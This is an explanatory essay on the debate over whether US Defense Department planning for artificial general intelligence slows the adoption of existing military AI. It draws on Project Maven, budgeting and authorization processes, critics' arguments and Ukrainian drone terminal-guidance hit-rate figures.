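# Does Preparing for AGI Delay the Military Use of Existing AI?

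## What do AGI preparation and AI adoption mean in defense?

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) every day. Software picks out vehicles in drone footage, puts possible targets on a shared map and drafts documents. Congress has also told the Department of Defense to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the thinking a person can. Officials and analysts disagree about whether this planning slows down the use of AI that already works.

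Critics of AGI preparation, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, argue that the country already has useful AI that its institutions have been slow to adopt. On this view, money and senior officers' time spent preparing for AGI, which does not exist yet, could have gone to getting working tools to units. Their opponents answer that buying today's tools does not prepare a military for a sudden jump in what AI can do. If such a jump came, a department that needs years to plan and buy would have no time left to prepare.

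Most of the debate is American and concerns the Department of Defense. Since September 2025, the department has also used the name Department of War under an executive order from President Trump. Only Congress can change the formal name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*), so both names appear in official documents.

### The vocabulary

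AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. This wording is close to that in a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The final law mentions AGI but does not define it, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Researchers dispute the definition and have proposed dozens. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another.

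Because AGI is vaguely defined, people can disagree about whether it already exists. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. If Huang and Brockman are right, preparing for AGI and adopting current AI are largely the same job, and there is much less to dispute about whether one delays the other.

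A safer definition of AGI preparation is planning, intelligence work, security measures and spending aimed at AI far more capable than today's systems. Congress used a similar definition when it ordered an AI Futures Steering Committee to make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, according to bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025).

Existing AI is AI that is already in use, or that the military could field now without a research breakthrough. It includes both image-recognition software from 2017 and current large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. However new it is, it counts as existing AI once the military can get access to it. The government also has a narrower category, "covered frontier models". Under the order in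 the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to qualify. The label concerns cyber risk, and a model can receive it without meeting any definition of AGI.

Fielding means giving operational units a working system. People often confuse it with adoption, which is the whole process of making a tool part of routine work: buying it, connecting it to data, testing it, training people and changing procedures. A department can field a chatbot quickly by giving everyone a login, but it has adopted the chatbot only when, for example, the tool has changed how a supply clerk does the weekly stock report and the clerk's commander trusts the result. Counts of users or licences are therefore evidence of fielding but only weak evidence of adoption.

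The last term, "discontinuous jump," means a rise in AI capability too large or too fast for normal planning and buying cycles to absorb. Whether a rise counts as a jump depends on the institution as much as on the technology. Eighteen months of steady improvement might be manageable for a software company that rewrites its plans every quarter, but could be a jump for an organization that fixes its budget two years ahead.

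### The office in charge

Until November 2026 the main office for this work was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, ordered its creation in December 2021 to succeed an earlier AI center, and had it report directly to her office. Its job was almost entirely adoption work. It was to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, break down internal barriers to adoption, build digital infrastructure for the rest of the department, and expand the use of tools that had already proved effective somewhere.

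In August 2025, Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which relied on the official announcement.

The office's new name is easy to misread because researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that go beyond human-level general intelligence. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and that the order gives the new term the same legal scope as the old one. A Pentagon paper about "super intelligence" may well describe an ordinary use of AI, such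 as truck maintenance. The renaming is no evidence that the office has turned from existing tools to AGI, and its programs continue as before.

### From prototype to unit

When a company or a military lab has a working prototype, it needs funding to continue beyond the first trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the four phases of the annual cycle through which the department plans its money. In the planning phase, the policy staff write guidance on what the force should look like. In programming, each service or agency draws up a five-year funding plan, and a central analysis office reviews it. Budgeting turns the first year of that plan into a request, which normally goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. Execution covers spending the money and checking what it achieved.

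The budget cycle typically begins more than two years before the fiscal year it funds. Fiscal year 2029 starts in October 2028, so a tool that first works in December 2026 misses the start of the 2029 cycle. Its backers can try to add it in a later phase or find room in an account that already has money, but either way they are asking other people to change plans they have begun to write.

The backers usually want the tool to eventually become a program of record, which has its own approved line in the budget plan. A prototype without that line depends on short contracts and the goodwill of whoever is funding it that year.

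A funded tool may still not work or be safe to connect, so testers have to find out how it performs with real users and real data. The rules for AI are still being developed. Congress ordered the department to set up a team that will write common standards for performance, testing and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

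The tool also needs an authorization to operate, which is formal permission to run on a military network. An authorizing official reviews the security risk and either accepts it or refuses. Permission for one network does not automatically extend to a more secret one. The CDAO said the chatbots on GenAI.mil, a site the department launched for its whole workforce in December 2025, are approved for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. An analyst who works with secret intelligence therefore needs a tool with a different approval. Congress has now told the department to set deadlines for authorizing officials when the software runs in the cloud.

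Real programs, including the best-known one, Project Maven, do not go through these steps in a neat order. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to have software find and tag objects in surveillance video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that puts many data feeds on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the department signed a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September.

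By that point several commands were already using Maven in real conflicts, well before it had its own line in the budget plan. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring "stable funding and resourcing" (DefenseScoop, 2026). His memo contained almost two dozen instructions. One moved the authorizing official's duties from an intelligence agency to the research office, and another shifted the contracts to an existing Army agreement.

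Measuring delay from a program's launch to its budget line overstates how long units waited for something useful. Nine years passed between Maven's launch and that memo, and some of that time may have been delay. But people were using versions of Maven along the way, and the 2026 product does far more than tag objects in video.

### Opportunity cost, and what exactly is scarce

The critics' case rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative you give up when you spend something. A brigade with $1 million left for the year might have to choose between a war game about an enemy with AGI and software that predicts which truck parts are about to fail. If it picks the war game and would otherwise have bought the software, the opportunity cost is the truck breakdowns the software would have prevented.

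Now suppose the rules allow the brigade to spend that $1 million only on exercises. The best alternative to the war game is then another exercise, so the war game takes no money away from the trucks. You therefore cannot work out an opportunity cost from the price alone. You also have to know what would otherwise have happened to the resource, which is often hard to find out in a large bureaucracy.

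AGI preparation could also divert resources other than money. One is the time of senior leaders, such as a deputy secretary, which Congress cannot increase by appropriating more funds. Another is staff who understand machine learning and have security clearances for secret work. A third is computing capacity, the chips and servers that train and run AI models. For secret work, this hardware must be in approved facilities, so spare capacity in a commercial data center may not help.

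Any one of the four can be scarce while another is plentiful. In its fiscal year 2026 request, the department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, including unmanned vehicles as well as software. MeriTalk reported that this was the first time they had a dedicated budget line. Spending on Maven has also surged. Yet in November 2026 an unnamed source told Vincent that Maven's program director had left the post and that several other senior jobs in the renamed office were empty. This is a single anonymous account, and jobs can be empty simply because nobody has chosen a candidate yet. Still, more money would not do much to speed up an office with those vacancies.

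Leaders' attention can shift without any change in the budget. When Feinberg moved the CDAO down the hierarchy, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run its predecessor, said the force would conclude that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued the reverse in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the move let the office work more quickly.

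Different forms of AGI preparation use different resources. A committee of senior officials that meets to discuss AGI takes hours of their limited time but needs almost no computing. A government effort to train its own giant model would need enormous numbers of chips and many specialists, but perhaps little of senior officials' time. To test the claim that AGI preparation diverts resources, researchers therefore need to specify which activity and which resource they mean.

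### The claims to test

For the critics' argument to succeed, all of the following must be true.

1. **Existing AI has large unused value.** There have to be tools which work now, which units lack or barely use, and which would make a real difference to them. If the unused tools are mostly mediocre, a delay costs little.
2. **AGI preparation takes up scarce resources.** It has to draw on something that is actually short, and in amounts big enough to notice. A small planning group paid from a generous budget would not qualify.
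3. **Those resources would otherwise speed up fielding.** If officials dropped AGI preparation tomorrow, the money, people or computing would have to go to existing tools and get them to units sooner. Where a tool is stuck waiting for an authorizing official's signature, extra research money will leave it waiting in the same queue.

The third claim is the easiest to take for granted. Evidence that the military is slow to use good AI and spends heavily on AGI does not show that the spending causes the delay.

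A critic who establishes all three has shown only that preparation causes some delay. Whether that delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a discontinuous jump is and how badly an unprepared military would cope with one. Advocates of preparation have their own arguments on both points.

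## Why do some practitioners say that preparing for AGI delays useful AI?

Horowitz and Kahn make the critics' case most fully in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, from September 2025. Horowitz teaches political science at the University of Pennsylvania and is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to the Council's podcast episode *Are We Ready?*, he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities under President Biden. Kahn studies military AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and security, Horowitz called himself historically "extremely bullish" on AI's value for defense, so he is not skeptical of AI in general.

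He and Kahn argue that AGI is probably not imminent, and that technologies with many uses bring benefits through diffusion, their gradual spread through an economy or an army. They say Washington is nevertheless fixated on AGI, and that this fixation hurts the adoption of useful AI.

### From talk of AGI to slow adoption

Horowitz and Kahn cited GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to argue that AGI is not imminent. They saw the model as an ordinary improvement, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared his company's research to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. They wrote that the best language models still had many of the weaknesses that models had in 2022, such as shallow reasoning, no long-term memory and a tendency to make things up. They also pointed out that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so a country racing toward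 it would not know when it had got there.

This part of the essay is out of date, because the models it describes are more than a year old and forecasts have changed. Horowitz and Kahn thought the competition over AI would more likely last a generation than a few years. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the trade outlet Defense One that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. Those experts may be mistaken, but in late 2026 critics can't just assume that AGI is far away.

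The claim about diffusion is stronger, and it does not depend on when AGI arrives. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to electricity. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later. Their other example is the combustion engine, which the German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented in 1876. The American company Ford led the early car market, and its lead owed much more to how well it made cars than to its engines. If AI follows this pattern, the country that builds the best model may gain less from it than a rival that puts a slightly worse one into every supply depot.

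In his ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz said that people who expect AGI to transform war often assume that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption, and that the history of military innovation suggests otherwise. He asked listeners to imagine AGI as 10,000 Einsteins who never get tired. They might find a material that makes aircraft harder to see on radar, a better battery, or a new way to detect submarines. An air force would still have to design an aircraft around the new material, test it, buy it and train people to fly it.

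He also doubted that AGI will arrive at one identifiable moment, though he allowed that it might. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, arguing that AGI is not a milestone and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on.

AI could spread faster than electricity did, because software does not need new wires in every street. The comparison with electricity is comforting because everyone had decades to catch up. If AI spreads in a few years, slow institutions will have much less time to learn, and Horowitz and Kahn's history offers little evidence about how they would cope.

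Their evidence that Washington is fixated on AGI consists of these examples:

- In a September 2024 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said AGI was "here and now" and cited predictions of one to three years.
- The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.
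- In June 2025 Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats.
- In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to make the Pentagon set up an AGI steering committee.
- The Biden administration issued executive orders that rested partly on the worry that AGI was near.
- President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 stressed frontier AI and new infrastructure.

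These examples show that politicians talk about AGI and sometimes legislate about it, but not that anyone took money or staff from a working tool. Horowitz and Kahn give no figures for diverted money or staff, and they name no military program that stalled. Among them, only Rounds's bill would give the Pentagon a specific AGI task, a steering committee, which would mostly take up its members' time.

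The Action Plan is odd evidence of a fixation on AGI. Horowitz and Kahn count it even though they admit that it avoids explicit mention of AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) also criticizes AGI talk, but it welcomes the plan because the plan leaves the term out. This commentary comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank whose donors include defense contractors. It concerns national AI policy in general and complains that the country lacks careful, evidence-based strategies for deployment and adoption. Yet the plan does call for adoption. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, quotes its aim to "aggressively adopt" AI. An administration can want both the most advanced models and the rapid use of current ones.

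The last step of the argument, from fixation on AGI to slow adoption, is the weakest. Horowitz and Kahn warn that Washington must make sure the pursuit of AGI does not hold back near-term adoption, but they give other reasons for why adoption is slow today. In government, they blame decades of bureaucratic process and agencies keeping their data apart. In private companies, they say, trials often fail because the new tool is hard to connect to existing systems or does not fit the problem. They cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilots never reach production. They never suggest that these companies failed because their managers were distracted by AGI.

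Horowitz told ChinaTalk that the US government might lag in adopting AI because of old bureaucracy, its budgeting system and the relationship between the executive and Congress. In August 2025, he and Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, asked about the department's own part in the delay in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, counts eight bottlenecks in the military's AI transformation. Because there are so many other possible causes, a critic of AGI preparation has to show that it adds a delay of its own.

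### What Horowitz and Kahn would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn want the government to train public employees of all kinds to use both general AI systems and ones made for their jobs. The training would cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. They would also give officials wider access to language models, which companies were then offering to agencies almost for free. They want better hardware, more computing power and better systems for managing data. They expect the government to need billions of dollars in procurement over a few years to adopt AI at scale, especially for the Pentagon.

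Many of the uses these practitioners have in mind are mundane, such as predicting which parts will break, managing supply chains, and getting through acquisition paperwork. They think success with these uses would also help companies by showing that a large bureaucracy can use AI effectively.

The Pentagon could accept this argument and still keep an AGI committee. Horowitz and Kahn say that officials should not stop thinking about AGI, and that some of the best policies for today would also bring more advanced systems sooner. Their examples are investment in the power supply and the research money in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law to support the American chip industry. Because this spending serves both purposes, it has no opportunity cost.

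Horowitz and Kahn oppose a race to build AGI, which would take far more chips and engineers than preparing for it. Their essay is therefore a much better argument against a new Manhattan Project than against the planning that Congress has ordered. In *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), Semafor summed up the essay as a call to invest in adoption at least as much as in AGI. This summary makes the essay sound like a dispute over budget shares, which Horowitz and Kahn never calculated.

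### Waiting for something better

Richard Danzig describes another way that expecting AGI could cause delay, even if the Pentagon spent nothing on it. Danzig was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and sits on the board of RAND, the research organization that published his paper on AI and cybersecurity, *The Fierce Urgency of Now*, in July 2025. In an interview that month, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the defense establishment was passive about AI and partly justified this by saying that AGI will change everything. An official who believes that has a reason not to work on today's tools. For example, they may not want to spend two years connecting a program to the supply database if they expect a far better one to replace it soon.

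Danzig had seen something similar in the 1990s, when he was the Navy's under secretary and wanted the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, were reluctant. The existing vaccine had drawbacks, and they preferred to wait for one that would work against every biological threat. Danzig had help from Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist who could tell them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. The military did vaccinate troops, but Danzig came away thinking the temptation to wait for fantasies is very strong.

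Danzig calls AI progress "spiky", a word he credits to Dave Aitel of OpenAI, because it is fast in some tasks and slow in others. He therefore does not think there will be a single day worth waiting for. AI is improving quickly at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. A military that gets a capable model first can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them, and can plant hidden ways into the enemy's systems as a deterrent. Danzig describes this advantage as significant but perishable, because rivals soon get similar models. If the Navy leaves its software unrepaired for a year while it waits for a better model, that model will not undo the break-ins that happened during the year.

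The belief he objects to resembles a religious one, and he says AGI will not come like the Messiah and sweep everything else away. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) also has a religious term in its title, eschatology, which is the theological study of the end of the world. Lindsay, a scholar of technology and security, wrote that the sheer excitement about AGI makes him suspicious. Critics of the AI industry make a related complaint outside defense. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about how AI affects society now.

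Danzig thinks advanced AI matters, though he is skeptical of AGI as a concept. He told ChinaTalk that he could not imagine leaving a superintelligence in the private hands of an AI company's leaders. He compares AI to the market economy, which took about two centuries to change Europe, and thinks AI could have effects as large in perhaps less than a decade. He now wants more real expertise among senior leaders, a working knowledge of AI among other officers, and closer ties with the companies that build the models. He expects this to help with whatever comes later as well.

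He also thinks some Pentagon leaders care only about today's readiness and munitions, while others put their hopes in technology that is decades away. In his view, AI requires decisions month by month or year by year, and hardly anyone's job is organized around that schedule.

The evidence that officials defer in this way consists of analogies and Danzig's own impression. When the host asked him for historical cases, he offered nuclear weapons, which led some people to think that the country could get by with weaker conventional forces. Neither that analogy nor the vaccine shows a Pentagon official turning down a working AI tool because AGI was on its way. Danzig's impression is still worth taking seriously because he has decades of experience with how such officials think.

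In the vaccine story, members of the Joint Staff already disliked the existing vaccine because of its burdens, and the universal vaccine gave them a respectable reason to do what they wanted to do anyway. Danzig says that officials use AGI to "rationalize" their passivity about AI, which suggests that the passivity came first. If so, officials who lose this excuse may find another, such as that the data are not ready or that the contract is too expensive this year.

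Danzig lists several other obstacles. The Army focuses on land and the Navy on the sea, so cyber warfare gets too little weight when the services divide up money and promotions. Unlike companies, the services can't be driven out by new competitors. Officers spend only two or three years in the military's cyber command before returning to their ordinary careers. These obstacles would slow adoption even if nobody had heard of AGI. Teddy Collins, a former Biden White House official who co-hosted the interview, said he had more often met officials with the opposite fault of thinking too small about what AI might do.

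### The argument from industry

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, a China and technology analyst, brought the argument to a wider public in an August 2025 *New York Times* essay, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* The long passages reproduced in New Savanna's blog post *NYTimes on AI* (2025) show that their main concern was civilian. They feared that the technology industry had become so enamored of AGI that it was alienating the public and passing up chances to use existing AI. They said Chinese companies were already busy using it.

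Unlike Horowitz and Kahn, Schmidt and Xu give figures. Companies were building data centers that can cost more than $100 billion each. Some, like Meta, were offering individual researchers signing bonuses above $100 million. Elon Musk's xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month. As evidence that AGI might be out of reach despite this spending, Schmidt and Xu cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of 475 respondents said that current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. Both that survey and GPT-5's lukewarm reception reflect AI as it was in early and mid-2025.

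This money is private, though, so the Army would not have received the $100 million if Meta had not paid it to a researcher. The spending could still hurt the military indirectly, because the military has to recruit from the same small pool of machine-learning specialists while paying government salaries. It could also help, because competition between the companies produces the models that the military adopts. Schmidt and Xu's figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

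A few months earlier, in March 2025, Schmidt had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (Fortune, 2025). It warned that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire, and proposed deterrence and international cooperation before superhuman AI got out of control. This is compatible with his later view, since someone can want governments to prepare for superintelligence and also want companies to make better use of current models. Schmidt also has a commercial stake in existing military AI. His company Swift Beat agreed in July 2025 to make drones for Ukraine.

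In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell grouped the *Times* essay with other writing from the same weeks as a sign that Washington's earlier consensus on AI was breaking down. Security publications have since applied the argument to the armed forces. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, contrasts an American pursuit of superintelligence with China's work on industrial AI and finds a similar effect in defense. A 2026 article on the same site nearly states the whole position in its title, *The AI race won't be won by the best model but by the fastest military*.

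The best-known people who make this argument are former officials, academics and a technology investor, all writing from outside the Pentagon. That leaves them free to criticize it, but they are not giving firsthand accounts of losing money from programs they run. Such an account from a serving officer would be stronger evidence than another essay.

The institutions behind these authors have also published differing views. In December 2025, a few months after it told readers to stop obsessing over AGI, CNAS (2025) published a commentary that urged humility, because no one knows whether AGI is possible, and asked what prudent steps people could take now. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn addressed a different problem in an article that the Council on Foreign Relations lists as *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The title is consistent with their earlier essay, since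 militaries can adopt AI too slowly for their commanders' needs but still faster than diplomats can manage. It suggests, though, that by then Horowitz and Kahn no longer saw slow adoption as the only problem with military AI.

### Three versions of the argument

Critics tend not to distinguish between the claims that preparing for AGI diverts money from useful AI, that it diverts attention, and that it gives officials a reason to wait. These three claims need different evidence and would call for different remedies.

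One version of the argument is that the Pentagon pays for AGI work with money that would otherwise have bought working tools. The most convincing evidence would be records showing, for example, that a budget office turned down a request for maintenance software and spent money from the same account on an AGI study. A large AGI project and an underfunded tool in the same year would be weak evidence if their money came from separate accounts. The claim would fail if AGI work cost very little compared with spending on existing AI, or if the offices that buy existing AI regularly ended the year with money they could not spend.

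The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns that overestimating AI can lead the Defense Department to misallocate resources. Its example is companies that sold language models as immediate replacements for human intelligence analysts. Because those models are existing tools, wasting resources on them does not support the claim that preparing for AGI delays useful AI.

Critics say preparing for AGI diverts the attention of senior leaders and their best technical staff from existing tools. To test this, researchers would need calendars, meeting agendas and the dates of decisions. If a deputy secretary took longer to approve existing tools once the AGI steering committee began to take up his afternoons, and nothing else had changed at the same time, that would support the critics. The claim would be doubtful if approvals took no longer than before, or if the committee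 met only twice a year and its members sent deputies.

The launch of GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot site, is some evidence against a general shortage of leaders' attention. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), the site went live 54 days after the order to launch it and had 1.7 million active users by August 2026, or more than 42 percent of the defense population. Leaders can evidently push an existing tool hard when they want to. But a site for the entire workforce is the sort of project that attracts their interest, so attention could still run short for a less visible tool, such as a program that plans fuel deliveries.

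Counting how often officials use certain words would have been an easy way to measure attention, but the order to write "super intelligence" has made such a count meaningless. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

In Danzig's version of the argument, officials **defer** useful purchases because they expect AGI. This can happen without any preparation for AGI. An official who is waiting for AGI to solve his problems may not be preparing for it, so Congress could abolish every AGI committee without reducing the delay. The remedy would be to persuade or order officials to use the AI they already have.

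Deferral would show up in memos and minutes where someone rejects or postpones a working tool because much better AI is coming. To test for it more broadly, researchers could survey program managers about when they expect AGI and then check how quickly their offices adopt current tools. If Danzig's mechanism is at work, those who expect AGI soonest should be the slowest to adopt. The reverse is quite possible, because people who are excited about future AI are often the first to try current tools. That result would suggest that expecting AGI speeds adoption rather than slowing it.

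Researchers would also have to separate justified waiting from unjustified waiting. If an office is about to sign a five-year contract for translation software and learns that a much better model will be available on its network in three months, its manager would be sensible to wait. Signing anyway could leave the office with worse software for five years. Danzig criticizes managers who wait with no date or particular model in mind, and who will have the same reason to wait next year.

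## What does existing AI deliver to a military, and what does delay cost?

The critics first claim that working AI systems could do far more for units that lack them. Small attack drones in Ukraine provide the clearest data, because crews launch many of them and can often tell whether they hit.

### Drones

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio and wears goggles that show video sent back by radio from the drone's camera. An enemy can cut the pilot off with a jammer, which transmits noise on the same frequencies. Jammers work best at close range, and soldiers put them near whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred meters before the target, when the pilot needs it most.

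With terminal guidance, software steers the drone over that last stretch. The pilot flies most of the way and marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the vehicle in each camera frame, measures how far it is from the middle of the picture, and steers to center it. The drone no longer needs a radio link, so it can continue the attack despite the jamming.

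Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that these systems could take over for the last 100 to 300 meters, and in some cases for the last 2 kilometers, which is beyond the range of any plausible local jammer. In the same conversation, Horowitz said that armies without such software can update other software to counter the jamming, harden the drone at extra cost, or change tactics to fool the jammers. But a better jammer can again defeat a drone that still needs its link.

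Ukrainian FPV pilots told Joshi that an average pilot hits the target with perhaps 15 to 20 percent of drones, while a well-trained pilot in an elite unit hits it with up to 70 or 75 percent. With AI guidance, he said, the hit rate was above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training.

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by that chance. An average pilot needs 5 to 7 drones per hit, while guided drones average 1.25. But each guided drone costs more because it needs a module with the camera software. The table illustrates the comparison with made-up prices of $500 for a drone and $200 for a module.

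| Who steers at the end | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, low estimate | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Average pilot, high estimate | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| Elite pilot, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 | $714 |
| Elite pilot, high estimate | 75% | 1.3 | $667 |
| Software, as Joshi reported | 80% | 1.25 | $875 |
| Software, if the true rate is half that | 40% | 2.5 | $1,750 |

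At these prices, guidance cuts an average pilot's cost per hit by well over half, and it would still save money if the module cost up to three times as much as the drone. For an elite pilot, the module costs more than it saves. It would have to cost less than about $70 to be worth fitting, or less than about $30 for the very best pilots. An army short of elite pilots might buy it anyway, since it can install a module much faster than it can train a pilot. Joshi thought this mattered especially for European armies, which are small and have no reserves.

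The 80 percent figure is the least certain of the three, because it seems to come from the companies that build the systems. Joshi also did not say which drones it counts. If a company counts only drones that locked on to a target, and half of all drones crash or lose their signal first, the hit rate per drone launched is 40 percent. That is still better than an average pilot. A drone with a $200 guidance module costs less per hit than one flown by a pilot with a 20 percent hit rate, as long as the guided drone hits more than 28 percent of the time.

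Misses also tend to cluster, which averages don't show. If a strong jammer protects a tank, the second ordinary drone will probably fail for the same reason as the first, and sending five more may achieve nothing. Guidance is therefore worth more than the table suggests where there is strong jamming, and less where there is none.

More recent accounts come from people who use the technology. In October 2026, Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, quoted a soldier who said the AI could pick out a target from a kilometer away, even when the pilot could not see it, and guide the drone in. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, cautions that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. These accounts show that soldiers have such systems and like them, but measuring how well the systems work requires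 a count of launches and hits.

Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reported in November that TENCORE's navigation module saves more than 30 percent of the ground robots that would otherwise be lost, according to statistics from combat units. Combat statistics are better evidence than test-range results, but these cover one company's product as it was moving to mass production. Three weeks later, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) described a Ukrainian brigade's test of the module as the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot. If that is right, the earlier statistics probably measured a more limited use of the module.

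None of this requires a frontier model. Horowitz said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that you don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons. Terminal guidance runs on a small computer inside the drone, so it hardly competes with AGI research for data centers, though the two could still compete for engineers.

Horowitz also explained why cheap hits matter to the United States. For almost two years, the Houthis in Yemen fired drones that cost $20,000 to $50,000 at ships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at the drones. A rich country can afford that against a militia for a while, but not against China. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists Eric Schmidt's drone company, Perennial Autonomy (formerly Swift Beat), among the key players in Ukraine's turn to AI, so an American firm is already selling drones that American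 units might want.

### Maven in the headquarters

The software in a drone has to follow one vehicle. A headquarters has to find thousands of them, decide which ones matter and choose what to fire at each. The Maven Smart System helps with all of these steps. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the process in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

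1. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it.
2. An analyst checks whether the label is right.
3. An operator selects the target on a map. The software then ranks the available aircraft or guns by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. Someone orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites.

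Large language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven's language model during the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. Claude is only one part of the larger system (Defense One, 2026), though press coverage has often described it as picking the targets.

The main benefit of AI for intelligence analysts is that they no longer have to look at everything themselves. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cukor's percentages are a rough impression from someone with a stake in the program, but the underlying problem is real. By 2024,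 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the corps between June 2023 and February 2024, and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

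A hundredfold saving in staff is a large claim, and the study does not give enough detail to check it. It has no table of targets, times or errors for the two cells, because it was about how the corps managed to build the software. The 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps practiced in simulations and fired live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers also worked alongside the soldiers during exercises, and it is unclear whether the count of 20 includes them.

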